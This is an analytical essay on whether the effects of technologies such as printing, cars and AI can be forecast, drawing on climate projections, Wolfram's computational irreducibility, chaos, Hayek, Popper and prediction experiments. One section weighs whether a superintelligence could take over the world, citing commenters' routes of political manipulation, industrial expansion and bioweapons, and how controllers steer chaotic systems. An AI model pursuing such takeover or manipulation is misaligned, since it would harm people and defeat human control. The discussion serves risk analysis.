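Tufekci's NeurIPS abstract, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, argues that technologies disrupt societies by making difficult things easy. Many institutions rely on difficulty, though nobody planned it that way. For instance, a carefully written job application used to be some proof that the applicant had made an effort. She thinks existing AI is already good enough to destroy many such proofs, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

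Yin, in *Invited talk*, a set of notes on the lecture, records four errors that she finds in early debates about a technology:

- People picture the new thing as a better version of an old one, as when they called cars "horseless carriages".
- They judge it by the wrong standard. They compared printed books with manuscripts by their pictures, when the text mattered more.
- They think about replacing one thing or one person at a time, and overlook what happens when millions of people use the technology.
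- They assume that whoever holds power now will control it. In 2012, Tufekci said, people around the Obama White House assumed that Democrats would always be better at using social media.

A research summary by her group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, uses cars to illustrate the third error. Replacing a few thousand of a city's horses with cars makes its streets cleaner. When millions of people own cars, they can move to the suburbs, and then they sit in traffic on the way to work.

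Some of her history goes further than the evidence. Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, reports that she told radiologists in a similar talk the same week that the Church "predicted" that printing would preserve the faith and sell more indulgences. Rubin's account shows what the Church bought. An order for indulgences is good evidence of what a bishop wanted printed that year, but it does not show that he had considered and dismissed what else a press could do.

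The NeurIPS abstract also claims that the arrival of printed books caused religious wars that killed a larger proportion of people than all later major wars and pandemics combined, but it does not specify the population. The deadliest of those wars in Germany, the Thirty Years' War, began in 1618, a century after Luther's protest, and rivalries between dynasties were a major cause. Even if Rubin is right about which cities turned Protestant, attributing the wars' deaths to printing would require much more evidence.

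Hindsight affects Tufekci's list, as it does Ball's iPhone example, because she started from consequences everyone now knows and worked backward. A fair count would include debates in which people got the important things right, but nobody seems to have done one.

Even if the list is accurate, it fits Ball's second premise less well than it first appears to, because people can correct an error once they know they tend to make it. A cautious cardinal in 1460 might have asked who else would buy a press and what they would print once books were cheap. He could have concluded that heretics would print too. He would then have correctly forecast the kind of trouble to expect, though not when it would come, how large it would be or that it would start in Wittenberg. Tufekci seems to believe in this sort of partial foresight, since her abstract calls "having the right nightmares" the first step.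 She also told the radiologists that people, herself included, are bad at predicting the future.

### Climate projections that came true

Tufekci's group lists climate change among the effects of mass car ownership that early enthusiasts overlooked. The enthusiasts may well have done so, but the basic science was in print before most people had seen a car. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a calculation of how carbon dioxide in the air affects the temperature of the ground. He mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, but his reasoning also implied that burning enough coal would warm the ground by adding carbon dioxide to the air.

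The first projections that gave future temperatures over time came in the early 1970s, long enough ago to check them against what happened. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for early papers that projected both temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. They found 11, containing 14 projections, and added three projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. For each of the 17 projections, they compared the projected warming after publication with the measured warming, up to 2017 at the latest. They chose papers by what they contained, not by whether they had proved right, so their sample avoids the worst of the hindsight problem.

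Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming within the uncertainty in the data. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A climate projection can go wrong in two ways, though. The modeller may misunderstand how the climate responds to a given amount of gas, or may understand it perfectly and guess wrongly how much gas people will emit. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues used a quantity called *forcing*, which measures how far greenhouse gases and other influences have tilted the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Its unit is watts per square metre. They then calculated, for each model and for the real world:

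implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would produce. For example, if forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre while the temperature rose by half a degree, the implied warming would be 1.85 degrees. A model that assumed too much gas can still get this figure right. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

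The best-known projection, made by James Hansen of NASA in 1988, shows why the correction matters. Hansen presented three scenarios, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress, and called one of them perhaps the most plausible. That scenario projected about 54 per cent too much warming. Much of the error came from assuming too much of certain gases, especially methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals that includes the CFCs once common in spray cans. Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs and later tightened the agreement into a phase-out, which probably explains part of that overestimate. Relative to the forcing he had assumed, the warming Hansen projected was consistent with what happened.

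Some of the success was luck. Several 1970s models left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans soaking up heat, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two mistakes roughly cancelled out. But the record as a whole is too good to be explained by luck, particularly as many people in the early 1970s thought that the world had been cooling. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* later reused the comparison, with temperatures up to 2020.

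The climate forecasters had two large advantages. They understood how gases trap heat, and that physics does not change from decade to decade. They also had to predict only one number, the average temperature of the Earth's surface, which many weather stations and ships were already measuring. They did not have to predict which towns would flood or which governments would fall.

Climate modellers also declined to predict what people would do. Hausfather and colleagues write that modellers "cannot be expected to accurately project future emissions", because these depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. Instead, modellers estimate how much warming each of several possible emissions paths would bring. Ball believes nobody can forecast how people will respond, and the modellers did not try to, so the success of their models does not refute his second premise. It does show that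 a forecast can be useful without predicting people's responses, if it describes what will follow from each of the main possible responses.

The slow pace of change helped here, too. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a warming trend has to continue for some time before anyone can distinguish it from ordinary variation and check a model against it. Because the warming was gradual, scientists had decades to do this. The Church also had decades, but it had no theory of how cheap books affect religious authority that it could have checked against events.

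### Foresight without a timely response

By the time of the 1988 testimony, American politicians had heard a warning that was right about the kind of change and roughly right about its size. World emissions still rose for decades, and ignorance was only a small part of the reason. IEP Bocconi's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, an essay on the unintended effects of inventions, points out that people who cause this sort of damage have no incentive to pay for a remedy when the costs fall on a large population, so regulators or courts have to compel them. One country can do that for a local poison such as asbestos, but the climate is global, so each government can leave the expense of cutting emissions to the others.

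That cannot be the whole explanation, because CFCs damaged the ozone layer worldwide and governments still agreed to limit them. A few chemical companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas most of the world's transport, heating and electricity ran on fossil fuels.

IEP Bocconi calls climate change a "known unknown" because experts can't say exactly how bad it will get but can give reasonable odds for a range of outcomes. The essay puts AI in a different class because no body of science yet lets anyone calculate its likely side effects. Understanding the technology would not be enough to foresee them. Chemists knew how to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser by 1912, but nobody suspected until much later that the run-off was feeding huge blooms of algae and creating dead zones in coastal waters.

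Forecasting a technology's consequences requires a stable relationship between the technology and its effects. For climate, the relationship between forcing and warming was stable enough that a projection made in 1977 held up when tested forty years later. The closest equivalent for printing is Rubin's estimate of how much a press raised a city's chances of becoming Protestant. The estimated effect fell by almost half between 1530 and 1600, as politics became more important and presses spread to more places. Even a forecaster who had measured the effect correctly in 1530 would have greatly overestimated it for 1600 by assuming it would last.

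## Why complex systems can be hard to predict

Climate scientists could forecast warming because they had found a stable relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature. In his essay *2023*, Ball argues that some questions have no such relationship behind them, so even a superintelligence would have to wait and see. He asks readers to imagine a planet with mountains but no water, which is about to gain an atmosphere, rain and seasons. Someone shows a superintelligent AI a map of the planet and asks exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the answer before they form.

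Ball is arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. According to Ball, Yudkowsky claims that such an AI could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film showing an apple falling. Ball replies that intelligence, which he defines as the ability to find patterns in data, is different from knowledge. People learn how cells, ecosystems and economies behave mostly by trying things out, in experiments and new businesses, and this takes time however clever they are. But he adds that not every interaction with a complex system runs into this limit.

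### A rule with no known shortcut

Ball takes the idea from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software company founder who calls it computational irreducibility. In Reason's interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he explained that the only way to learn how an irreducible process turns out is to run it step by step.

His favourite example is a *cellular automaton*, a row of black and white cells from which a fixed rule produces the next row, then the next. Under the rule that Wolfram numbered 30, the colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when either of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new cell is black only when both of the others are white. Here are the first four steps from a single black cell, with # for black:

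```
. . . . # . . . .
. . . # # # . . .
. . # # . . # . .
. # # . # # # # .
# # . . # . . . #
```

The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports that computers have run the rule for a billion steps without the column starting to repeat, and that 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are black. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether there is a quick way to find the colour of a cell far down it. The obvious way to find the millionth cell is to run the whole pattern, which takes roughly a trillion cell updates. He also tried to train neural networks to predict the column, without success.

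Rule 150 looks just as simple, but it has a shortcut. A new cell is black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. To find the color of a cell in the column next to the middle one, write its position in binary and count the zeros at the end. The cell is black if that count is odd. A million in binary has 20 digits and ends in six zeros, so anyone with a pencil can work out in a few minutes that the millionth cell is white.

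So a system that follows a simple rule can still be hard to predict, and nobody can tell by looking at a rule whether it has a shortcut. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 has none, but when he offered the prizes he had wondered about it for more than 35 years without finding a proof. If this is so hard to settle for a row of black and white cells, Ball is unlikely to know it about rivers, and he presents his view of the planet as a conviction he hasn't proved.

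Irreducibility is also a weaker obstacle than Ball suggests when he says that nothing can outrun nature. It means that no method can do much less work than the process itself, but a fast machine can do the same work in less time. Wolfram knows the first billion cells this way. To simulate a planet exactly, a computer would have to follow every grain of sediment and every gust of wind, and it is hard to imagine a machine doing that faster than the planet does. That difficulty comes at least as much from requiring exactness as from the lack of a shortcut.

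### Small errors that double

A second obstacle is *sensitivity to starting conditions*, which scientists call chaos. A pebble can change which way a trickle of water turns, and the trickle may become a river, so even an enormous computer would need a perfect map to predict the river's course. Rule 30 is hard to predict only because of the amount of work involved, since we know its starting row exactly. In a chaotic system the work may be easy, but nobody can measure the starting point precisely enough.

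The *logistic map*, a formula that ecologists have used as a crude model of animal populations, shows how this happens. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the second gives 0.5376. Now suppose that the true starting value is 0.3 but someone measures it as 0.300001, an error of one in a million:

| Step | True value | Forecast | Gap |
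|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

For ten steps the forecast is excellent, and by step 20 it is useless. The error roughly doubles at each step, so while it is still small:

error after *n* steps ≈ starting error × 2ⁿ

If an error doubles at each step, it grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, so an initial error of one in a million becomes about as large as the quantity being forecast. Each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting state extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

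Yet the logistic map has a shortcut. Any number between 0 and 1 is the squared sine of some angle, and each step of the map doubles that angle. To find the value at step 1,000, we can multiply the starting angle by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and take the squared sine, without computing the 999 steps in between. The shortcut doesn't help if our starting measurement is imperfect, because it also multiplies the error in the angle by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. So a process can be chaotic even when a formula solves it. A process may also have no known formula, which makes it hard to predict even if we know its starting state exactly. Ball's planet is probably both chaotic and without a known formula.

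Weather is a familiar example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and season. Better thermometers would help a little, but errors also come from computer rounding, gaps in the theory and ultimately quantum effects, which no instrument can remove. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this took exponentially more computing power, as the doubling rule would imply.

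The formula gives the length of a forecast in steps, and a step can take any amount of time. A forecast that is good for 20 steps lasts 20 days if each step takes a day, and 20 years if each step takes a year. This partly supports Ball's third premise, that slower progress does not remove the obstacle to foresight. Slowing a chaotic process does not let anyone predict more steps ahead, but it does give people more time before the forecast fails, which matters a great deal to a government that needs ten years to build something.

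It is not obvious what would count as a step for AI. If each step is the release of a new model, slower capability progress would put more time between steps. But many steps may be reactions to models that people already have. For example, applicants use AI to write job applications, employers use AI to screen them, and applicants then write for the screening software. Those reactions could continue at the same pace even if nobody released another model. And nobody has shown that society follows anything like the logistic map, so we can't use the figure of 20 steps to estimate how far ahead anyone can predict the consequences of AI.

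### Predictable patterns in unpredictable systems

The most serious objection to Ball's argument is that a general answer about where the water will go is easy to give and would be very useful, yet his wording rules one out. Water runs downhill and collects in basins, so a settler with the map could avoid building in the deepest valley.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether this kind of rough forecast is still possible when the details are hard to compute. They took Wolfram's 256 simplest cellular automata and tried to *coarse-grain* each one, which means replacing it with a blurred version that keeps some features and discards the rest. They grouped the cells into blocks, chose a way to turn each block into a single cell, and looked for a new rule that would run the blurred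 version correctly by itself. For every possible starting row, blurring the row and then running the new rule had to give exactly the same result as running the original rule and then blurring.

Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. One was rule 146, whose patterns look random. They grouped its cells in threes and called a block black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. That makes forecasting easy, because a stretch of black blocks loses one block from each end at every step. A stretch of nine shrinks to seven, five, three, one and then none. Each step of rule 128 equals three steps of rule 146, so the stretch will be gone after 15 steps of rule 146. A small change to the starting row can alter more and more of the individual cells, but this forecast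 stays the same as long as the same blocks start all black.

Another example, which resembles a social question, is Rule 184, a toy model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that space is free. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and recorded only how many cars each pair held. This coarser version shows where the traffic jams are, even though it omits which half of a pair a single car is in.

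Other writers have sometimes overstated these results. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) and *Prediction* (2010) both report that rule 110 became simple and predictable when Israeli and Goldenfeld blurred it. But the simple version is rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. It captures only the fact that rule 110 never produces one particular pattern of five cells, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this forecast trivial. A useful forecast of rule 110 would have been impressive, because the rule can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256, apart from its mirror images and colour-reversed versions, that anyone had proved to be irreducible. Blurring rule 146 gives a much more useful forecast, but nobody had proved that rule irreducible.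 Rule 30 was among the 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not blur at all, and they suspected that they had just run out of computing power.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's work proves that a system can be irreducible in detail yet predictable in some respect, but not that the predictable part will be interesting. In the longer paper, they offer evidence that almost any cellular automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough, because the same short rule governs blocks of every size. They also found that a system usually allows several coarse-grained versions, but not every version an observer might want. This matters for forecasts about society because the things people care about, such as wages or wars, may not be the predictable ones.

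The predictable features of a complex system are sometimes the ones people want to know, as with climate. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the average temperature depends mainly on sunlight and the greenhouse effect and hardly at all on today's winds. Similarly, *Prediction* puts the number of air molecules in a room at about 10²⁵, and each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet a cheap thermostat can control the room's temperature.

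### Averages, close contests and changing rules

Some questions about how AI will affect society resemble questions about climate. A forecaster might estimate what share of office work AI will be able to do more cheaply than people, or how much electricity data centres will use, without knowing what each firm will do. Errors about individual firms will partly cancel out, as the movements of molecules do.

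Other questions, such as who will win a national election, sound equally broad but depend on details. The 2016 American presidential election was so close in the deciding states that a forecaster could have predicted the national vote to within one percentage point and still have named the wrong president. Averages are little help with such events because a president, a chief executive or a small group of engineers can sometimes send a country or an industry in a different direction, whereas no single molecule can change the temperature of a room.

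Heninger and Johnson describe two ways in which even averages can become unpredictable. In some chaotic systems, the long-run pattern depends on how the system starts, so nearby starting points can lead to different kinds of behaviour. In others, the pattern keeps changing as the system runs. Both seem possible in societies. An early court ruling might determine whether a country ends up with a few giant AI companies or many small ones. And the habits that a forecaster measured before AI may change once people have it, whereas climate scientists could rely on the physics of carbon dioxide staying the same.

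Ball's second premise is that nobody can usefully forecast how people and institutions will respond to a technology. Computational irreducibility and chaos support this for detailed questions, and for broad questions whose answers depend on a detail, but not for averages and slow trends. Ball partly accepts this limit, since he writes that physics, biology and economics all give people imperfect ways to predict what happens when something disturbs a complex system. To defend the premise, he would also need evidence about people that the responses they care about most are among the unpredictable ones.

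### Whether a superintelligence would need to predict

Ball wrote *2023* to explain why he doubts that an AI could take over the world. His critics mostly accept his mathematics but reply that gaining power does not require exact prediction. One reader commented under the essay that forecasting the position of every river is far harder than doing all the work in an economy, and that an AI able to run an economy could seize power by ordinary means. The reader gave the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over through politics, industrial expansion and biological weapons. Another reader thought that an AI would only have to manipulate people as a dictator does, but much more effectively. The blogger alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, agrees with Ball that superintelligence is not omniscience, but says the danger begins when AI can navigate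 complex systems better than people can.

Commenters on the website LessWrong made a similar reply to Heninger and Johnson, who had used pinball as an example of chaos. One pointed out that a good player keeps the ball in places where the next shot is manageable, rather than calculating the ball's whole path in advance. Another argued that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push soon has a large effect.

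The logistic map shows that a system can be controlled even when it can't be predicted far ahead. If *x* is exactly 0.75, the next value is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is 0.75 again. If someone starts at 0.750001 and leaves the system alone, *x* will be far from 0.75 after about 20 steps. But someone who measures *x* at every step and nudges it back by a millionth or two can hold it there for as long as they like, without ever looking more than one step ahead.

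The LessWrong discussion also identified two limits on steering a chaotic system. A controller who loses contact with the system soon loses control of it, and less clever opponents can cancel the controller's pushes if they watch the system and correct it more often. An AI that tried to take over a country would face governments, firms and perhaps other AI systems also trying to steer it. This supports Ball's argument, but it depends on how fast and alert the AI's opponents are, which irreducibility doesn't determine. Irreducibility limits people and machines alike, so it is no reason to think that a machine couldn't be much better than people at dealing with a world that neither can predict.

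A superintelligence might also predict more than people can. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram thinks AI could help find new "pockets" of reducibility, which are parts of a complicated process that do have a shortcut. He still expects irreducible surprises to remain. Heninger and Johnson likewise think a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, but that it couldn't predict most of the detail.

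Besides irreducibility, Ball counts on other obstacles to a takeover, such as knowledge that is scattered among many people or kept secret. His example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, where no single employee knows everything the company can do. alont answers that secrets leak, and reports that nine TSMC engineers were caught in 2025 photographing confidential diagrams of its newest manufacturing process. This is a good answer to Ball's point about secrecy but a weaker one to his point about know-how that nobody has written down, since a thief with the diagrams might still be unable to run the factory.

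If economies and societies are too complex for a superintelligence to predict, as Ball argues, they are too complex for him to predict as well, yet he needs some forecast of them to reassure anyone about what AI will do. He could reply that unpredictability is a greater obstacle to plans than to accidents. Taking over the world would require a long series of steps to succeed, and each surprise could make the plan fail, whereas a financial panic or a collapse in demand for some kind of labour needs no plan. That is a reasonable defence of his doubts about takeover, but it doesn't make unplanned disasters any less likely. Ball acknowledges that his argument does not cover anything close to all the risks of AI, and that he does not know what AI will do to jobs.

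Still, Ball calls an existential catastrophe from AI "highly unlikely", and uses that judgement to reject a ban on AI development. This is a coarse forecast about a complex system. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* suggests asking only whether everyone dies and accepting that the finer details may be wrong. Ball's "highly unlikely" answers that question, so he must think that people can make some coarse forecasts about AI and society. If they can, he cannot use irreducibility to dismiss other people's coarse forecasts, including the alarming ones, without showing what is wrong with each.

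## Why people's reactions are hard to predict

Chaos and computational irreducibility would make the rivers on Ball's planet hard to predict even if nobody lived beside them. Societies are hard to predict for two further reasons: people change their plans when they hear forecasts, and some invent things that no forecaster had thought of. If these difficulties are serious enough, they could still justify Ball's second premise, that nobody can usefully forecast how people and institutions will respond to a technology, even for fairly broad questions.

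### Merton's list of causes

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a paper on why deliberate acts so often have effects that nobody expected. He pointed out that such effects can be welcome.

The most obvious cause is ignorance. Some effects depend on so many circumstances that nobody could predict them. With enough time and effort, people could predict other effects, but they have to act before they know enough. A second cause is error, especially the assumption that what happened before will happen again. Clayton Christensen made roughly this mistake when he expected established phone makers to beat Apple as established firms had beaten other newcomers.

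Merton called another cause the "imperious immediacy of interest," in which people want the first result so much that they do not consider later ones. The Church's orders for printed indulgences may be an example, though nobody knows what the bishops considered. Strong values can also keep people from considering later results. Merton took his example from Max Weber, who thought some Protestants worked hard and spent little out of religious duty, and so built up the wealth that later weakened their religion.

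Merton's last cause is prediction itself. A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Merton thought that Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer had this effect. It helped persuade workers to organise, and their bargaining slowed the process. The philosopher Karl Popper later called this kind of influence the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek myth whose family brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. A forecast can also make itself true, as when a rumour that a bank is failing leads its customers to withdraw their money.

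This does not always defeat the forecaster. Suppose that a candidate would win 54 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that she loses half a point for every point by which a poll puts her above 50, because complacent supporters stay at home:

result = 54 − 0.5 × (forecast − 50)

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. For example, if a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get 54% of the vote, voters might react to the forecast so that she gets 52%, while a forecast of 52.7% would turn out to be right even after voters reacted to it. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that some such forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result. To find it, though, the pollster must know how strongly voters react to polls, and can learn that only from earlier elections. Someone who forecasts that AI will replace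 most junior programmers has much less evidence about how many students will choose another subject in response, or how firms will respond if too few programmers graduate.

Merton's list classifies why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, but it doesn't show how often they fail. People can also address several of the causes it lists by looking for errors, paying for research, or making themselves think about later results. So the list is better at explaining why people often don't foresee consequences than at supporting Ball's stronger claim that they can't.

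### Hayek and knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts an economy runs on never exist in one place. Each person has some of them, often incomplete or contradictory, and forecasters could not remove this obstacle by trying harder. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. Such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", he wrote, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. Ball credits Hayek with the idea behind his example of the chipmaker TSMC.

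Hayek was arguing that central planners lack the local facts they would need to direct an economy. Forecasters lack the same facts, even though they only want to predict what people will do. To predict what a small accountancy firm will do with an AI model, one might need to know which partner hates the current software and which client is about to leave. The partners know these things, but even they may not know how they will use the model until they have tried it for a few months.

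The same essay also gives a well-known example of a predictable reaction. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without knowing why the price rose. A forecaster who hears about the mine can predict this without knowing which manufacturers will switch to another metal.

Hayek wrote that economic totals are steadier than their parts because people keep adjusting, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", and that there are too few parts for chance variations to average out. He gave no figures for this. If he was right, gas molecules are a poor comparison for firms, because economic totals stay steady only while people can keep adjusting, whereas a room's temperature stays steady without anyone's effort. If firms hand their purchasing to AI agents, the agents would make these adjustments instead, and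 the totals could become either steadier or less steady.

### Popper's argument about discoveries

Popper's main target was historicism, his name for the belief that scholars can find laws of history and use them to predict its course. He had Marxism particularly in mind. In the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, he set out an argument that *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an online essay, goes through step by step. The core of it is:

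1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. In support of the second, Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An article in Mises Wire, an online economics magazine, explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. For example, someone in 1957 who understood exactly how the internet would work would already have made much of the discovery.

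This is convincing about the content of a discovery, but a forecaster can sometimes describe a discovery's effects without having made it. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping atomic bombs on cities. The physicist Leo Szilard did not think of the nuclear chain reaction until 1933. Wells did not know how to build a bomb, and the ones in his novel keep exploding for days, but he foresaw the kind of weapon and the kind of damage it would do. Sunil Paul similarly described ride-hailing in a patent before the iPhone existed. Both examples stand out now because they came true, so we cannot infer from them how often such guesses succeed.

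The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, since new knowledge may influence history without making all of it unpredictable. Popper acknowledged this in the same preface, writing that economists can still predict what will happen under given conditions and that his argument rules out predicting history only so far as new knowledge affects it. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, a blog post disputing a broader version of the claim, gives supply and demand as an obvious case of successful prediction, which Popper could have accepted. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that his argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. Popper's first premise is, after all, a general statement about what drives history.

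In its narrower form, the argument still supports Ball's view, because people's responses to a technology include discoveries. Uber's founders were responding to the smartphone when they found a new use for it, and nobody could have predicted everything they would learn without learning it first. The argument also does not depend on the speed of progress. If AI companies stopped releasing models tomorrow, lawyers, teachers and thieves would keep finding uses for the models they already had.

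### The same songs in eight worlds

People also copy each other, and an experiment with pop songs shows how much difference this can make. Nobody can normally tell whether a success was bound to happen, because history happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by setting up eight copies of the same artificial music market.

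The sociologists built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked for free. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers and young adults. The sociologists randomly assigned a fifth of them to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song in every world started with no downloads. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the worlds had to come from what happened inside them.

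The sociologists ran the experiment twice. The first time, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, with 7,192, each world listed its songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, so that earlier visitors' choices were harder to miss. Each world had about 700 people.

Seeing other people's choices made the songs' success more unequal. In both experiments, popular songs got a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment.

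It also made success harder to predict. To measure this, the sociologists calculated the gap between each song's share of the downloads in one world and its share in another, then averaged the gaps over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Two groups would differ a little by chance even if nobody copied anyone, so the sociologists also split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured the gaps between the halves. The gaps between worlds were larger than the gaps between halves in both experiments, and more so in the second. In an example Watts later gave in the *New York Times*, the song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

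The likely explanation is that some songs got a few early downloads, partly by luck, and this led later visitors to try them first. The typical visitor listened to only one song, so a small early lead could grow quickly. The stronger effect in the second experiment may therefore have come partly from people clicking on whatever was at the top of the page. The second experiment also had a higher share of female participants (74 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the first), but the sociologists doubted that this mattered much.

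Quality still had some effect. If we measure a song's quality by how well it did among people who chose independently, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Salganik and colleagues suspect that this is why experts in music and film so often fail to pick hits. The experts may judge quality well, but success also depends on who happens to choose first.

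People may copy each other less when they choose a career or a medical treatment than when they make a trivial decision like downloading a free song. But the site had no advertising, critics or friends recommending songs, and the sociologists expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

The experiment supports Ball on questions such as which AI product will dominate, or which of several customs will take hold in schools. Knowing more about the products would help only a little. But a forecast that a few songs would do far better than the rest would have been right in every world. Someone worried about a handful of companies controlling AI might find that kind of forecast useful, even without knowing which companies they would be.

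### Predicting what happens to a family

In the song experiment, nobody had detailed information about the listeners. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much such information would help with prediction. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues invited researchers to predict what had happened to thousands of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Interviewers had spoken to the parents when the child was born and returned several times, later questioning teachers and the children as well. By the time the child was nine, the data held 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families.

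The organisers chose six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had joined a training programme. Teams received these outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. This was easier than true forecasting because they could see how other families with children of the same age had turned out. Valid predictions came from 160 teams, many using machine learning.

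The organisers scored each set of predictions against always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions ÷ squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

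A simple statistical model did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to what had happened.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictions, argues that scores are hard to compare across the yes-or-no outcomes because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Among the families whose outcomes the teams could see, only 6 per cent had been evicted, while in 21 per cent the carer had lost a job. Someone who predicted no evictions would have been right about 94 per cent of those families but would have missed every family that was evicted.

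A follow-up study looked for the causes of the failure. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divided the error in two:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error arises because families that look identical in the data turn out differently. (Wolfram uses "irreducible" in a different sense. Here it means that better analysis of the same data can't remove the error, though better data might.) Learning error arises because researchers have too few families to work out the true average for each type. Asking more questions should reduce the first error, but it can increase the second. Even if all 12,942 questions had only two answers, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

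The researchers interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children's grades were far from the best model's predictions. One boy, Charles, was at an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term the study measured, he had moved to the basement and was playing video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. The father of a girl the researchers call Bella died unexpectedly after she turned nine, and she struggled afterwards. No survey at age nine could have recorded either event. These are explanations after the fact, and 40 interviews can't show how much of the total error came from such events.

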